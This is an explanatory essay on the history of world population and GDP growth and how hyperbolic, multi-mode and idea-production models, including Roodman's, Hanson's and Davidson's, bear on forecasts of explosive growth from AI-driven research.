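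His other test, summarised by the blog Athenarium, compares regions that lost contact when the last ice age ended. By 1500 the Old World, which had the most land and so room for the most people, had the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, with cities, agriculture and elaborate calendars, followed by mainland Australia, whose people were hunter-gatherers. The small island of Tasmania lacked even the boomerang and bone needles. Britain also fell behind continental Europe after the sea cut it off around 5500 BCE.

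Kremer's model predicts this ranking, and a simple time trend could not explain it. But there are only a few regions, and they differed in more than population. Athenarium cites Jared Diamond's argument that Australia had no major plants or animals suitable for domestication, so a larger population might not have helped it much. A large continent is also likely to have more useful species, which makes the effects of population and geography hard to separate.

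### How uncertain the ancient figures are

Kremer relied on Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) for the years from 10,000 BCE to 1900. Its figures after 200 BCE come mainly from historical sources such as Roman and Chinese censuses, and the earlier ones from archaeology and anthropology. McEvedy and Jones jokingly admitted that they had occasionally "pulled the figures out of the sky."

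Guinnane (2023, *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*) argues that results based on McEvedy and Jones's 1978 atlas are unreliable. Guinnane writes that for most countries the figures before 1500 are little more than guesses, as are many later ones. McEvedy and Jones often inferred a country's population from their view of its economy, so the figures are poor evidence about how the economy grew. They also rounded heavily, and the atlas lacks the research published since 1978.

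Some of this affects Kremer's regression directly. He argued that random errors would work against his model, because an estimate that is too low makes growth in the following period look too fast, so small populations appear to grow quickly. That defence does not cover rounding or the atlas's economic assumptions, which are not random errors. His better point is that McEvedy and Jones did not have his theory in mind. They thought population rose after major inventions and then levelled off.

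Rounding alone makes early growth rates very uncertain. The estimates of world population are 5 million in 5000 BCE and 7 million in 4000 BCE. If both are correct to the nearest million, annual growth could have been between 0.017% and 0.051%. The actual errors are probably much larger. Modern estimates of Australia's population in 1788, for example, range from 300,000 to 1.5 million.

Agreement between different series provides little reassurance, because similar estimates are not necessarily correct, as the economist Brad De Long notes in a paper on the website of Equitable Growth. Some of the supporting evidence has the same weakness, since Oded Galor's work relies heavily on the atlas, according to the Long Now Foundation. Fowler also used his law to judge the data. He dismissed the atlas's estimates for the period before 1000 BCE, which did not fit the law, and said that the law strengthened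 the estimates that did. This is circular, because his evidence that the law held in prehistory was its agreement with such estimates.

The overall acceleration doesn't depend on any of these guesses. Between 1900 and 1990 population grew by 1.3% a year. If it had always grown that fast, the 1.6 billion people alive in 1900 would have descended from a single couple in the fourth century, so growth must have been much slower for most of the past. The ancient data are too weak to show whether the growth rate rose smoothly or in steps, or whether the exponent was exactly 1. Von Foerster's group gave their exponent a margin of error below 1%, which could be right only if the 24 estimates had no errors in common. World GDP estimates have the same problem because De Long's output series, as Hanson (2000) explains, uses the same population figures.

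### The break in the 1960s

The growth rate of world population peaked in the 1960s at slightly over 2% a year, when the doubling time was about 33 years. It has since fallen to just under 0.9%, for a doubling time of nearly 80 years. The absolute increase has changed much less, so growth over the past half century has been closer to linear than to exponential or hyperbolic. World population reached 4 billion in 1974, and each further billion has taken 11 to 13 years.

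The growth rate of world population, plotted against population size, rises until the 1960s and then falls. A straight line from the 1960s to the present reaches zero growth at about 12 billion people, so a logistic curve with that ceiling describes recent decades fairly well. But growth slowed because couples chose to have fewer children, not because of the crowding that the logistic equation assumes. Crowding should have made people poorer and raised death rates, but incomes rose and death rates fell.

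Demographers call this shift from high to low birth and death rates the demographic transition. Death rates usually fall first, so population grows quickly until births fall too. According to Marchetti and colleagues, infant mortality in Finland began to fall in 1799 and fertility in 1890. They argue that the long delay makes it doubtful that parents had fewer children simply because more children survived.

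Kremer emphasises income, which for most of history meant faster population growth as it rose. At modern incomes, further rises mean slower growth, because time spent raising children costs parents more in lost wages, especially as women's pay rises, and parents invest more in each child's education.

In the full version of his model, this reversal follows from the acceleration. Population takes time to respond to better technology. While ideas came slowly, population could keep up, and income stayed near the Malthusian level. As the number of people grew, ideas came faster, until population could no longer grow quickly enough to keep income down. Income then rose past the point at which families have fewer children, and population growth slowed. The break therefore reflects a change in the Malthusian link between better technology and more people, and doesn't refute the link between people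 and ideas.

This matters for forecasts because a population whose growth slows for these reasons does not necessarily have a ceiling. In Kremer's model, population could level off, grow without limit or shrink towards zero, depending on how many children people have at very high incomes. A logistic curve can produce only the first of these outcomes.

The United Nations' 2024 projections show world population peaking at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s and then declining slowly. These projections depend on assumptions about future fertility, and small differences in fertility compound over generations. In 1992 the UN published seven projections for 2150, quoted by Marchetti and colleagues, that ranged from 4.3 billion to 694 billion people.

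## World GDP

World population growth has slowed since the 1960s, but world output still doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing 3.6% a year. Output therefore supports the view that human growth accelerates over the long run better than population does. Roodman also prefers output because he considers it a better guide to how much a society can innovate. But for most of history nobody measured output, so economists have had to estimate it from population.

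### Output calculated from population

The longest series is from De Long's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present* (1998). De Long multiplied Kremer's population figures by an estimate of income per person. For early periods, he estimated income from population growth. Between the early nineteenth century and about the Second World War, each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person, and De Long applied this relation to all earlier history. He relied on the Malthusian argument that population grows faster when people are better off, so its growth rate indicates how well off they were.

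Ancient populations grew so slowly that De Long's early estimates of income per person are nearly constant. Population growth of 0.05% a year implies an income only $58 above the level at which population stays constant. His early output series is therefore the population series multiplied by a nearly constant number that itself depends on population, so it is no more independent of the population record than Roodman's series.

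Roodman doubts the relation itself, because it comes from a period when incomes were rising above the Malthusian limit and De Long applied it to a period when the limit still held. It also conflicts with later estimates by the economist Angus Maddison, in which income per person fell from $467 in 1 CE to $453 in 1000 CE. De Long's method has it rising from $404 to $494. De Long also multiplied growth between 1800 and 2000 by four to allow for better and more varied goods. Roodman left this factor out because goods had been improving before 1800 too, by an unknown amount.

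Roodman's series starts from Maddison's figures. For dates before 1500 that Maddison didn't cover, Roodman assumed that income rose and fell with population. His series therefore has income falling slightly between 1300 and 1400, from $551 to $541, although historians think that Europeans who survived the Black Death became richer. Maddison's work also depends on the population record. According to *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a research document for the book *What We Owe the Future*, Maddison filled gaps with McEvedy and Jones's population atlas and relied on it heavily for all dates before 1500.

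In Roodman's series, population multiplied by 42 between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, while income per person rose by about 17%. Output per person accounts for a much larger share of growth in the last thousand years. Maddison (2001), in *The World Economy*, estimates that population has grown 22-fold since the year 1000 and output per person 13-fold, which together raised world output nearly 300-fold.

Some historians reject the assumption that ancient incomes were flat. A historian of the ancient world writes in Book and Sword's *Economists vs Historians on Economic History* (2015) that there is quite a bit of evidence against De Long's assumptions. If this is right, his series misses real rises and falls in early output and is even less suitable for testing how smoothly growth accelerated.

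### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson used De Long's series, with newer population estimates for the period before 10,000 BCE. Because one term in his sum of four exponentials was hard to interpret, he preferred a model with only three modes and an extra constant for each transition. If x is what the old mode would produce and y what the new one would, total output is

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, this is a simple sum. When a is large, the economy switches abruptly to whichever mode is bigger. When a is close to zero, the two modes blend and the growth rate changes slowly.

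| Mode | Doubling time | Date it became the larger part | Constant a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | start of the series | none |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 0.094 |

These constants imply that the growth rate covered the middle 80% of the distance from hunting to farming in about 2,400 years, or less than three farming doubling times. The same part of the move to industry takes about 430 years, from roughly 1806 to 2234, or 68 industrial doubling times. Relative to doubling time, the move to farming was therefore much faster. Hanson's explanation is that farming competed with hunting for land and labour, while farming and industry helped each other. Better farming freed workers for industry, and industry supplied better tools to farms.

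The three-mode model has an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. The three-mode model has an advantage in this comparison because it has eight adjustable constants and a hyperbola has at most three. A fairer test is what the models would have predicted from older data. Using figures only up to 1900, Hanson's sum of four exponentials predicts that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. The three-mode model, which he prefers, predicts only 22-fold.

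More recent growth also counts against the three-mode model. Halfway through a transition, the model's growth rate is the average of the old and new rates, so it implies growth of about 5.2% a year for 2000 to 2019. Actual growth was 3.6%. De Long's allowance for better goods would add roughly 0.7 points, which would still leave growth well below what the model implies for an economy on its way to doubling every 6.3 years.

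Hanson extrapolated the next mode's doubling time from those of earlier modes. Each doubling time was about 150 to 240 times shorter than the one before, and dividing the current 6.3 years by such factors gives 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. To estimate when the next mode would begin, he assumed that each mode would multiply output by about as much as earlier modes had. By that estimate, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting give dates between 2067 and 2120.

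This forecast rests on very few cases. History contains only two transitions between economic modes, and Hanson gets a third ratio by comparing hunting with the growth of animal brains. The forecast also depends on the model, since the sum of four exponentials gives a next doubling time anywhere from 0.05 to 4 years. Hanson wrote in a later version that the pattern only "weakly suggests" such a change, though in Overcoming Bias' *Testing My Growth Model* he still expected one within a century or so, with the economy moving to monthly or faster doubling within five years.

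Roodman also objects that, taken literally, the model implies that the industrial mode already existed among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago but was too small to notice. Hanson's suggestion that each mode needs a large enough economy is more plausible, but then the equations describe when growth changed without explaining why.

### Roodman's random process

Roodman wanted a single rule that would hold from 10,000 BCE to the present and allow for accidents such as plagues and wars. If Y is world output, his model is roughly

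growth rate = sY^B + δ + random shock

The term sY^B is the hyperbolic law. The constant δ is negative if things wear out or people forget skills. The shocks affect all later growth, because a plague that reduces output also reduces sY^B. Roodman fitted the model using the probability of each observation given the one before it.

Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each time output doubles, its growth rate therefore rises by about 46% and the next doubling takes about two thirds as long. Starting from output in 2019, output reaches infinity in 2047 in the median simulation, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The probability that output never reaches infinity is about 1 in 10^69, even though the model includes randomness, which Roodman had hoped would make infinity avoidable.

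Randomness greatly affects the timing if the simulation starts in 10,000 BCE. Roodman found that the median history explodes in 1527, but in a set of twenty simulated histories, one explodes by 3000 BCE and others still haven't by 5000 CE. Actual output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories. When he included the data back to 1 million BCE, 97.8% of simulated histories never took off. Either humans were very lucky or the model is missing something important, and Roodman thinks the model is certainly incomplete.

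His best argument for the model comes from economic theory. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Doubling the labour, capital and skills is like adding a second identical economy, so output doubles. If technology doubles too, every input becomes twice as productive and output reaches four. The economy now has four times as much output to reinvest. If this adds four units to each input, the inputs triple from two to six and output rises ninefold to 36. Growth speeds up because everyone can share the same ideas, as in Kremer's model of population.

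Standard growth models avoid this result by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model. Roodman argues that constant growth comes from that assumption. His argument is a good reason to take acceleration seriously, but it doesn't show that the real economy has followed one rule throughout.

Roodman tested the model by fitting it only to the data before each date and then checking how unusual the next observation was. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of what the earlier data implied. The four observations since 1990 were all low. If the model were right, high and low values would be scattered at random, so these runs are evidence that the industrial revolution was a real break and that growth has since fallen below the trend.

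Between 2000 and 2019, actual world output doubled, while the simple hyperbola that Roodman draws through the data rises about 2.5-fold. The curve's growth rate reaches nearly 9% a year by the middle of 2026.

The date when GDP is predicted to become infinite has also moved later. Roodman's median date was 2031 using data up to 2000 and 2047 using data up to 2019, so nineteen more years of data delayed it by sixteen years. Revised hyperbolas for world population also gave later dates after population growth slowed.

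The model does much worse with output per person. For the world average, the estimate of B rises to 1.7, and the median simulated history explodes by 6600 BCE. Income per person stayed nearly flat for thousands of years and then rose suddenly, and a smooth law can't easily produce both. So the apparently steady acceleration of total output before 1800 comes almost entirely from population estimates, while output per person looks more like a break.

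Roodman doesn't expect infinite output, because new technology takes time to spread and the economy depends on a limited flow of energy. In one of his simulations, explosive growth uses up natural resources and then output collapses. He concludes that long-run growth is unstable and could produce a boom, a crash or a mixture of the two.

### Was there only one break?

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, thinks the ancient data are too poor to show accelerating growth. His paper *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) examines the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. Growth clearly rose around the industrial revolution, but he found almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. A single transition would fit the data at least as well. He traced Kremer's population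 estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

A small calculation supports his doubts. The usual estimates put world population at 4 million in 10,000 BCE, 168 million in 1 CE and about 425 million in 1500. On these figures, annual growth accelerated from 0.037% before 1 CE to 0.062% after it. But if there were really 252 million people in 1 CE, one and a half times the usual estimate, growth slowed slightly, from 0.041% to 0.035%. An error of that size is entirely possible.

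In the comments on Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that the figures between 1 CE and 1500 may be useless. But he argued that discarding them removes only one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration, and also removes some evidence against it. He regards a single accelerating law as simpler than three exponentials, which have more constants to adjust. The data are better after 1500, and three exponentials with sudden jumps between them fit the acceleration since then very badly.

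That is a good argument against sudden jumps, but a single industrial transition could have been slow. In Hanson's version, the transition takes more than four centuries, and growth speeds up throughout. The data since 1500 therefore can't show whether the industrial revolution continued an ancient acceleration or began a new one. Only earlier growth rates could show that, and nobody knows them well.

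Roodman replied in the same discussion that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, although any value above 0 makes growth accelerate and output eventually reach infinity. Garfinkel accepted this. A value of 0.5 is harder to detect in noisy data than a value of 1, so evidence against B = 1 is weaker evidence against acceleration in general.

Roodman also complained that Garfinkel had no explicit statistical model. Any curve fits history if the analyst can attribute every gap to error, so a useful model must specify how large the errors should be and whether one error makes the next more likely. The criticism is fair. Roodman's model is better in this respect because it can be tested this way, but it failed the test in the nineteenth century and again after 1990.

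Roodman's and Christiano's views were closer than this suggests, because Roodman was open to the idea that growth had accelerated in episodes, possibly all of them in the past. He particularly liked Garfinkel's use of radiocarbon data, where the number of dated remains serves as a rough measure of population. These data suggest that farming brought separate accelerations in different regions. Christiano trusted them less, because people who change how they live also leave different kinds of remains.

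Roodman added that past episodes don't rule out another. Garfinkel agreed that if the growth rate has jumped twice, a natural estimate puts the chance of at least one more jump above 50%. But that estimate gives no date, whereas extrapolating a hyperbola gives one within decades.

### Steady growth at the frontier

World output grows partly because poorer countries adopt technology from elsewhere. They can't keep growing this way once they have caught up, so economists pay attention to the frontier, the countries with the most advanced technology. Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, notes that output per person in the United States rose about tenfold in 125 years, or 1.8% a year. Roodman gives an average of 1.7% since 1820. Growth since 1900 has stayed close to 2% a year, with recessions and recoveries but no lasting acceleration.

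This is hard to reconcile with a hyperbola. World output grew about a hundredfold between 1820 and 2019, so if frontier growth had depended on world output with an exponent of 0.55, it would have become more than twelve times faster. Growth in total US output has probably slowed, because population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. Adding 1.7% a year for growth in output per person gives total growth of about 4.6% a year in the 1820s and 2.4% in the 2010s.

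Roodman replies that nobody has a good explanation for such steady growth. Some economists attribute it to population growth, but the population growth rate in the United States fell by three quarters while income per person kept rising at the same rate. He can't rule out that the last two centuries were a temporary departure from accelerating growth, or the start of a slowdown. Still, a trend isn't more likely to end just because nobody can explain it. Income doubled almost five times in two centuries of 1.7% growth, and this period is much better measured than any before it.

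The economist Thomas Philippon questions whether growth is even exponential. He proposes that productivity grows linearly, rising by a constant amount each year, which he calls additive growth. Productivity here means total factor productivity, the part of output that economists can't attribute to the quantity of labour and capital.

Output per person can't have followed one straight line over the period Jones describes. To rise tenfold in 125 years by equal yearly amounts, it would have had to grow by 7.2% a year at the start and 0.7% at the end. Productivity is harder to judge because it usually grows more slowly. At 1% a year, it takes about 70 years to double. Over one doubling, a straight line and an exponential with the same start and end points are never more than about 6% apart, so modest errors in measuring capital or working hours could hide the difference. Additive growth could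 also fit a longer record if the yearly amount increased from time to time, such as after a major invention, but each increase would add a constant to the model.

### What would separate the forecasts

| Description | Forecast | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| One break, then steady growth | World output rises about 12-fold or less in a century | Frontier growth that rises for several decades |
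| Additive productivity growth | Productivity now growing at 1% a year doubles in a century, where an exponential would give 2.7-fold | A growth rate that stays at 1% while productivity doubles |
| Hanson's modes | Output rises 100-fold to 1,000-fold in a century even without a new mode, and far more with one | A doubling time that stays well above 15 years |
| Roodman's process | Explosive growth, most likely between 2031 and 2063 | Growth still near 3% in the 2060s |

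The steady forecast assumes growth of at most 2.5% a year, which Roodman expects if catch-up ends and population growth slows. Hanson's range comes from his two models, and the sum of exponentials gives the lower end.

World output growth over the next few decades should be enough to distinguish steady growth from Roodman's hyperbola, as long as nobody refits the curve each time its forecast is wrong. The growth rate would be less useful for anticipating one of Hanson's transitions, because he expects a new mode to exist on a small scale, growing at its own fast rate, well before it affects the total. A sector that doubles every two years adds only about 0.35 percentage points to world growth when it makes up 1% of output, but 3.5 points about seven years later, when it makes up 10%. Economists would therefore have to watch fast-growing sectors, most of which slow down long before they transform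 the economy. Whether AI could be an exception depends on returns to research and on how much human work it can replace.

For the distant past, the most useful evidence would be population estimates that don't depend on the atlas, especially for the period between 5000 BCE and 1500 CE. Roodman tested how errors in the old figures would affect his results by lowering or raising the ancient output estimates by up to a factor of 2.7. B stayed between 0.49 and 0.62, and the median explosion date stayed between 2043 and 2050. Using De Long's series instead also made little difference to B. But these tests shift the early figures together, or replace them with others that rely on the same population estimates. They show that B is above zero in the record as a whole, but not that growth rose smoothly.

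As with population, the long-run acceleration is clear despite the weak data. If world output had always grown at 3.6% a year, its rate from 2000 to 2019, output in 1725 would have been as low as the estimate for 10,000 BCE. It is also well supported that frontier growth has been steady since the nineteenth century, because the records for that period are much better. The exact exponent, the number of earlier breaks and any date for an explosion are far less certain.

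AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* leaves open whether forecasters should give more weight to the long acceleration or to recent slow growth. For the next decade or two, the recent record is the better guide, because its data are more accurate and a hyperbola has already overestimated growth since 2000. The older record matters more for forecasts over a century, because it shows that growth rates have changed enormously before, and two hundred steady years are too few to rule out another change.

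## When diminishing returns imply a ceiling

For about 80 years, income per person in the richest countries has grown at a steady rate while the number of researchers has grown exponentially, as Davidson (2021) points out in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* The same percentage gain now takes far more research than it used to. Such facts don't show that progress is nearing a limit, though people often conclude that they do. Returns diminish when each further step takes more effort than the one before, but there is a ceiling only if, at some point, no amount of effort makes a further step possible.

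The table compares three outputs that start at 1 and have diminishing returns: the square root of the input x, 1 plus the base-10 logarithm of x, and 10x/(x + 9), which has a ceiling of 10.

| Input | Square root | 1 + logarithm | Ceiling of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 10 | 3 | 9.2 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 5 | 9.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 7 | 9.9999 |

The logarithm looks like the worst of the three until the input passes about a billion. It then overtakes the output with a ceiling and keeps growing. How steeply returns diminish over the observed range is therefore a poor guide to whether there is a ceiling.

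Growth over time also depends on how fast the input grows. If the input rises tenfold every year, its square root rises about 3.2-fold a year, which is exponential growth. Its base-10 logarithm rises by 1 a year, which is linear growth. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, estimate in *From AGI to ASI* that the effective computing power available for AI grows about tenfold a year, counting better algorithms as additional chips. They conclude that AI capabilities could grow linearly, exponentially or at some pace in between.

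A limit on the input can also put a ceiling on the output. If the input can't exceed a million units, the logarithmic output can't exceed 7, although its formula has no maximum.

### The equation for ideas

Knowledge differs from the outputs in the table because it accumulates. A laboratory with a constant budget still knows more every year. Economists usually describe this with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

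dA/dt = c·R^λ·A^φ

A is the level of technology, R is research effort and c is a constant for how productive research is in general.

The exponent λ measures the effect of doing more research at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is 0.8, they make only 74% more, because some of them duplicate each other's work.

The exponent φ measures how existing technology affects further research. It is above 0 if earlier discoveries make new ones easier, as microscopes did for biologists. It is below 0 if researchers have already made the easy discoveries. At −1, each doubling of A halves the amount that the same research effort adds to it in a year.

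With fixed research effort, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(φ−1). If φ is below 1, this rate falls as A rises, even if earlier discoveries help later research somewhat, and each doubling takes 2^(1−φ) times as long as the one before. At φ = −10, each doubling takes 2,048 times as long as the last, so growth practically stops, but no value of φ produces a ceiling. A ceiling requires an extra factor that falls to zero at a finite level of A, such as the bracket in the logistic equation.

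If effort grows exponentially at rate n, this raises the growth rate of technology, while increasing difficulty lowers it. These effects balance when technology grows at λn/(1 − φ). With λ at 0.8, φ at −1 and effort growing by 5% a year, technology grows by 2% a year. Technology can therefore grow exponentially despite severe diminishing returns, but only while effort keeps growing.

Effort may also depend on technology itself. Suppose R is proportional to A^s, so that s measures how strongly better technology increases research effort. Substituting this into the equation gives

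dA/dt proportional to A^(λs+φ)

Growth accelerates if λs + φ is above 1. When φ is below 1, the same condition can be written as

s × λ/(1 − φ) > 1

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call λ/(1 − φ) the return to research. Feedback overcomes diminishing returns if this return multiplied by the strength of the feedback exceeds 1.

The table works through the three cases with λ at 0.8. In the last column, effort is proportional to technology, so s is 1.

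| φ | Fixed effort: length of each doubling relative to the last | Effort growing 5% a year: eventual growth rate of A | Effort proportional to A: length of each doubling relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 8% | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 5% | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 4% | 1.15 |
| −1 | 4 | 2% | 2.3 |

In the top row, growth slows, holds steady or accelerates under the same diminishing returns, depending only on what happens to research effort. In the bottom row, growth slows even though every improvement in technology leads to more research.

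The constant c does not appear in the condition, so more productive research makes progress faster but does not affect whether it accelerates. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches the same result with a similar model, and adds that AI could enter a self-amplifying phase before anyone can see the acceleration. Fast progress in AI is therefore not evidence that AI is speeding itself up, and AI could be doing so even while progress looks steady.

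### Research that keeps getting harder

Nicholas Bloom and three other economists documented the falling productivity of research in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady growth has needed more and more research. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. They estimate that each doubling takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

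That increase built up over about 45 years and more than twenty doublings, so each doubling took about 14% more research than the one before. If the research force had also doubled each time, it would have grown much faster than the difficulty did.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff considered such a case in 1985. In the version in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, AI researchers run on the chips they improve. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one and the one after that six months, so the infinite series of doublings ends after four years. If each doubling takes 14% more research than the last, the first three take 2, 1.1 and 0.65 years, and the series still ends within five. The calculation ignores the time needed to build factories and the physical limits of chips, so it isn't a forecast. But it means that falling research productivity can't by itself rule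 out acceleration.

In 2018, the computer scientist Edward Felten used a different example, chess, on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). For more than thirty years, the ratings of the best chess programs rose almost in a straight line, while computing power and algorithm performance both grew exponentially. Felten argued that if designing better machines is like chess, the yearly gain in intelligence is proportional to the logarithm of intelligence. Intelligence after time T is then roughly T log T, so a tenfold increase in time, from T = 10 to T = 100, increases intelligence only about twentyfold. He found such diminishing returns very plausible, though he acknowledged that nobody could be sure.

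Even under Felten's assumption, intelligence has no ceiling. Because chess ratings are logarithmic, the same record also shows exponential growth in the odds of winning. Neither scale measures how much more research a better AI can do, which determines the strength of the feedback.

Evidence about AI software is more relevant. Cunningham and colleagues cite two studies of software and AI algorithms which found that φ alone is below 1, so progress would slow if research effort stayed fixed. They estimate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency (the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level) by the growth rate of research effort. This works as long as efficiency grows at a steady rate. They assume that efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, which gives a return of 1.

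A return of 1 is the borderline if AI does all the research and a doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the same chips can run. The estimate could easily be wrong in either direction. Published figures for yearly efficiency gains range from 1.5-fold for small models to 10-fold for the whole process of building a model. If effort triples each year, those figures imply returns of 0.4 and 2.1.

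### From more people to more AI researchers

In a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson asks whether world output could grow by more than 30% a year before 2100. At 30%, it would double every 2.6 years. Davidson argues that growth accelerated in the past because more ideas led to more output, more output to more people, and more people to more ideas. Falling fertility then broke this loop, but he argues that AI systems that can replace human workers would restore it, because more output could pay for more AI.

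The explanation of past growth relies on the mechanism in Kremer's population model. Davidson calls an input "accumulable" if higher output increases its supply. Machines have always been accumulable, and so were people when food was scarce. Because everyone can share the same ideas, growth can accelerate if workers, machines and technology are all accumulable, even though ideas get harder to find.

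The evidence for smooth acceleration in ancient times is weak, which counts against this account. Davidson concedes that most research on very long-run growth instead describes a single structural change around the industrial revolution, and that Roodman's model did not predict how fast that change happened. In support of the loop, he cites Kremer's finding that isolated regions with larger early populations later had more advanced technology. He concludes that the loop probably mattered but was not the only cause.

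The case for future acceleration doesn't depend entirely on this history. Many models that economists designed to explain the steady growth of the last century also predict explosive growth if machines can replace workers well enough. These models are a stronger basis for the argument than population estimates for 5000 BCE, but their prediction is untested because no economy has ever met that condition.

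Davidson dates the break in the loop to about 1880, when fertility in developed countries began to fall even though incomes were rising. Growth in frontier income per person stopped accelerating around 1900, about when this explanation would predict.

Sharper diminishing returns could also have ended the acceleration. If research became much harder in the twentieth century, AI might not restart the acceleration. Davidson replies that in several growth models, growth would have kept accelerating despite the observed diminishing returns if population had kept responding to output. In these models, falling fertility would have ended the acceleration even if returns had diminished much less. These results make the fertility explanation more likely, but they come from the kind of model in dispute, and Davidson considers some uncertainty reasonable.

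The same theory predicts a slowdown if AI doesn't replace researchers. World population growth is falling, so the number of researchers will probably grow more slowly too, and growth in income per person should decline. Davidson thinks there is about a 75% chance that models of this kind explain the recent period of steady growth. Without major progress in AI, he expects growth to be slower than exponential, but not to reach a ceiling.

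The claim about AI is the most disputed. Davidson imagines robots that can do any human job more cheaply than a person. An economy could then increase its workforce by building more robots, much as a preindustrial economy did by feeding more people. In some of the models, robots don't need to replace people this completely, but automating a fixed set of tasks gives only a temporary boost to growth.

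David Thorstad, a philosopher, argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption because ideas get harder to find, slow stages of research hold up fast ones, and physical resources are limited. Davidson replies that his models already include the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and that research effort grows fast enough to overcome it once AI can do the work. This is a good reply if AI can do nearly all the work, so the dispute is mainly about slow research stages and limited resources.

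One model Davidson considers treats every task as essential, so the slowest one eventually limits overall growth. In his example, machines make unlimited bread and cheese but people still assemble the sandwiches, so sandwich production can't grow faster than assembly. This would explain why a century of automation hasn't raised the growth rate. Farming, for example, became so productive that it shrank to a small share of the economy, and further improvements in farming now hardly affect total growth.

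Davidson replies that full automation would leave no slow human task, and that companies could reorganise their work to avoid the tasks machines can't do. The economy could still need a few things that only people can provide, perhaps because customers want a human carer. Regulation, mining and experiments in the physical world could also slow growth. He thinks there is a less than even chance that one of these bottlenecks prevents 30% growth, but admits he spent very little time on the question.

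The wider economy shows few signs of acceleration so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. This is good evidence that an economic explosion is not already under way, but weaker evidence about later decades, because in the models the effect becomes large only once automation is nearly complete.

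Davidson's main estimate of the probability of explosive growth by 2100 is above 10%. He multiplies a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a chance of more than one third that it then causes explosive growth. Both inputs are judgements, and the report predates today's AI systems. Elsewhere in the report, he gives an overall estimate of about 30%.

### Measuring the loop inside AI companies

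Cunningham and colleagues study a smaller loop, in which AI improves the algorithms used to build its successors. They ask whether progress would accelerate without more human researchers or more computing power. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates for each model from many benchmarks.

They estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. With a return to research of 1, progress accelerates only if those 4.5 points at least double research effort, which requires each point to add about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

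To estimate the actual gain, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points more. They assume that the earlier model gave engineers no measurable benefit and that current models make them four times as productive, as Anthropic's engineers reported. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a compound gain of 9% per point. Doubling efficiency would then increase research effort by slightly less than half, so the loop is too weak to sustain an acceleration.

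The fourfold figure is probably too high. It comes from the engineers' own impressions, and engineering is only part of research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, surveyed technical workers, who reported gains of 1.4-fold to 2-fold. A twofold gain would be 4% per point.

The result is uncertain for other reasons too. If algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold, and research effort still triples, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7% a point. A fourfold gain in productivity would then make the loop strong enough, but a twofold gain would not. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising. On the other hand, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If this means total research effort is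 growing faster than assumed, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

The calculation is most useful for identifying what AI companies would need to measure. Two of the paper's authors call its numbers "very loose" in a note for METR (2026). They don't find any of the arguments for an early slowdown overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

### Bottlenecks, and limits that really are ceilings

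The loop could weaken as AI improves, because research needs computing power as well as better algorithms. In 2024, about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If AI researchers can't replace those experiments with better reasoning, more researchers will be waiting for the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an attempt to estimate how well research labour can replace computing power, but its results were inconclusive.

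A shortage of computing power could even create a ceiling where algorithms have none. Suppose that capability is

C = min(A, T) × T

where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is the computing power used for training. If T stays at 100, better algorithms raise capability until A reaches 100, and then C stays at 10,000 however good the algorithms become. Cunningham and colleagues offer this as an extreme illustration of evidence that algorithmic progress has helped large models more than small ones. They also give another explanation for the evidence, which is that researchers may have looked for methods suited to large models because computing power kept growing. In that case, they might find other methods if it stopped.

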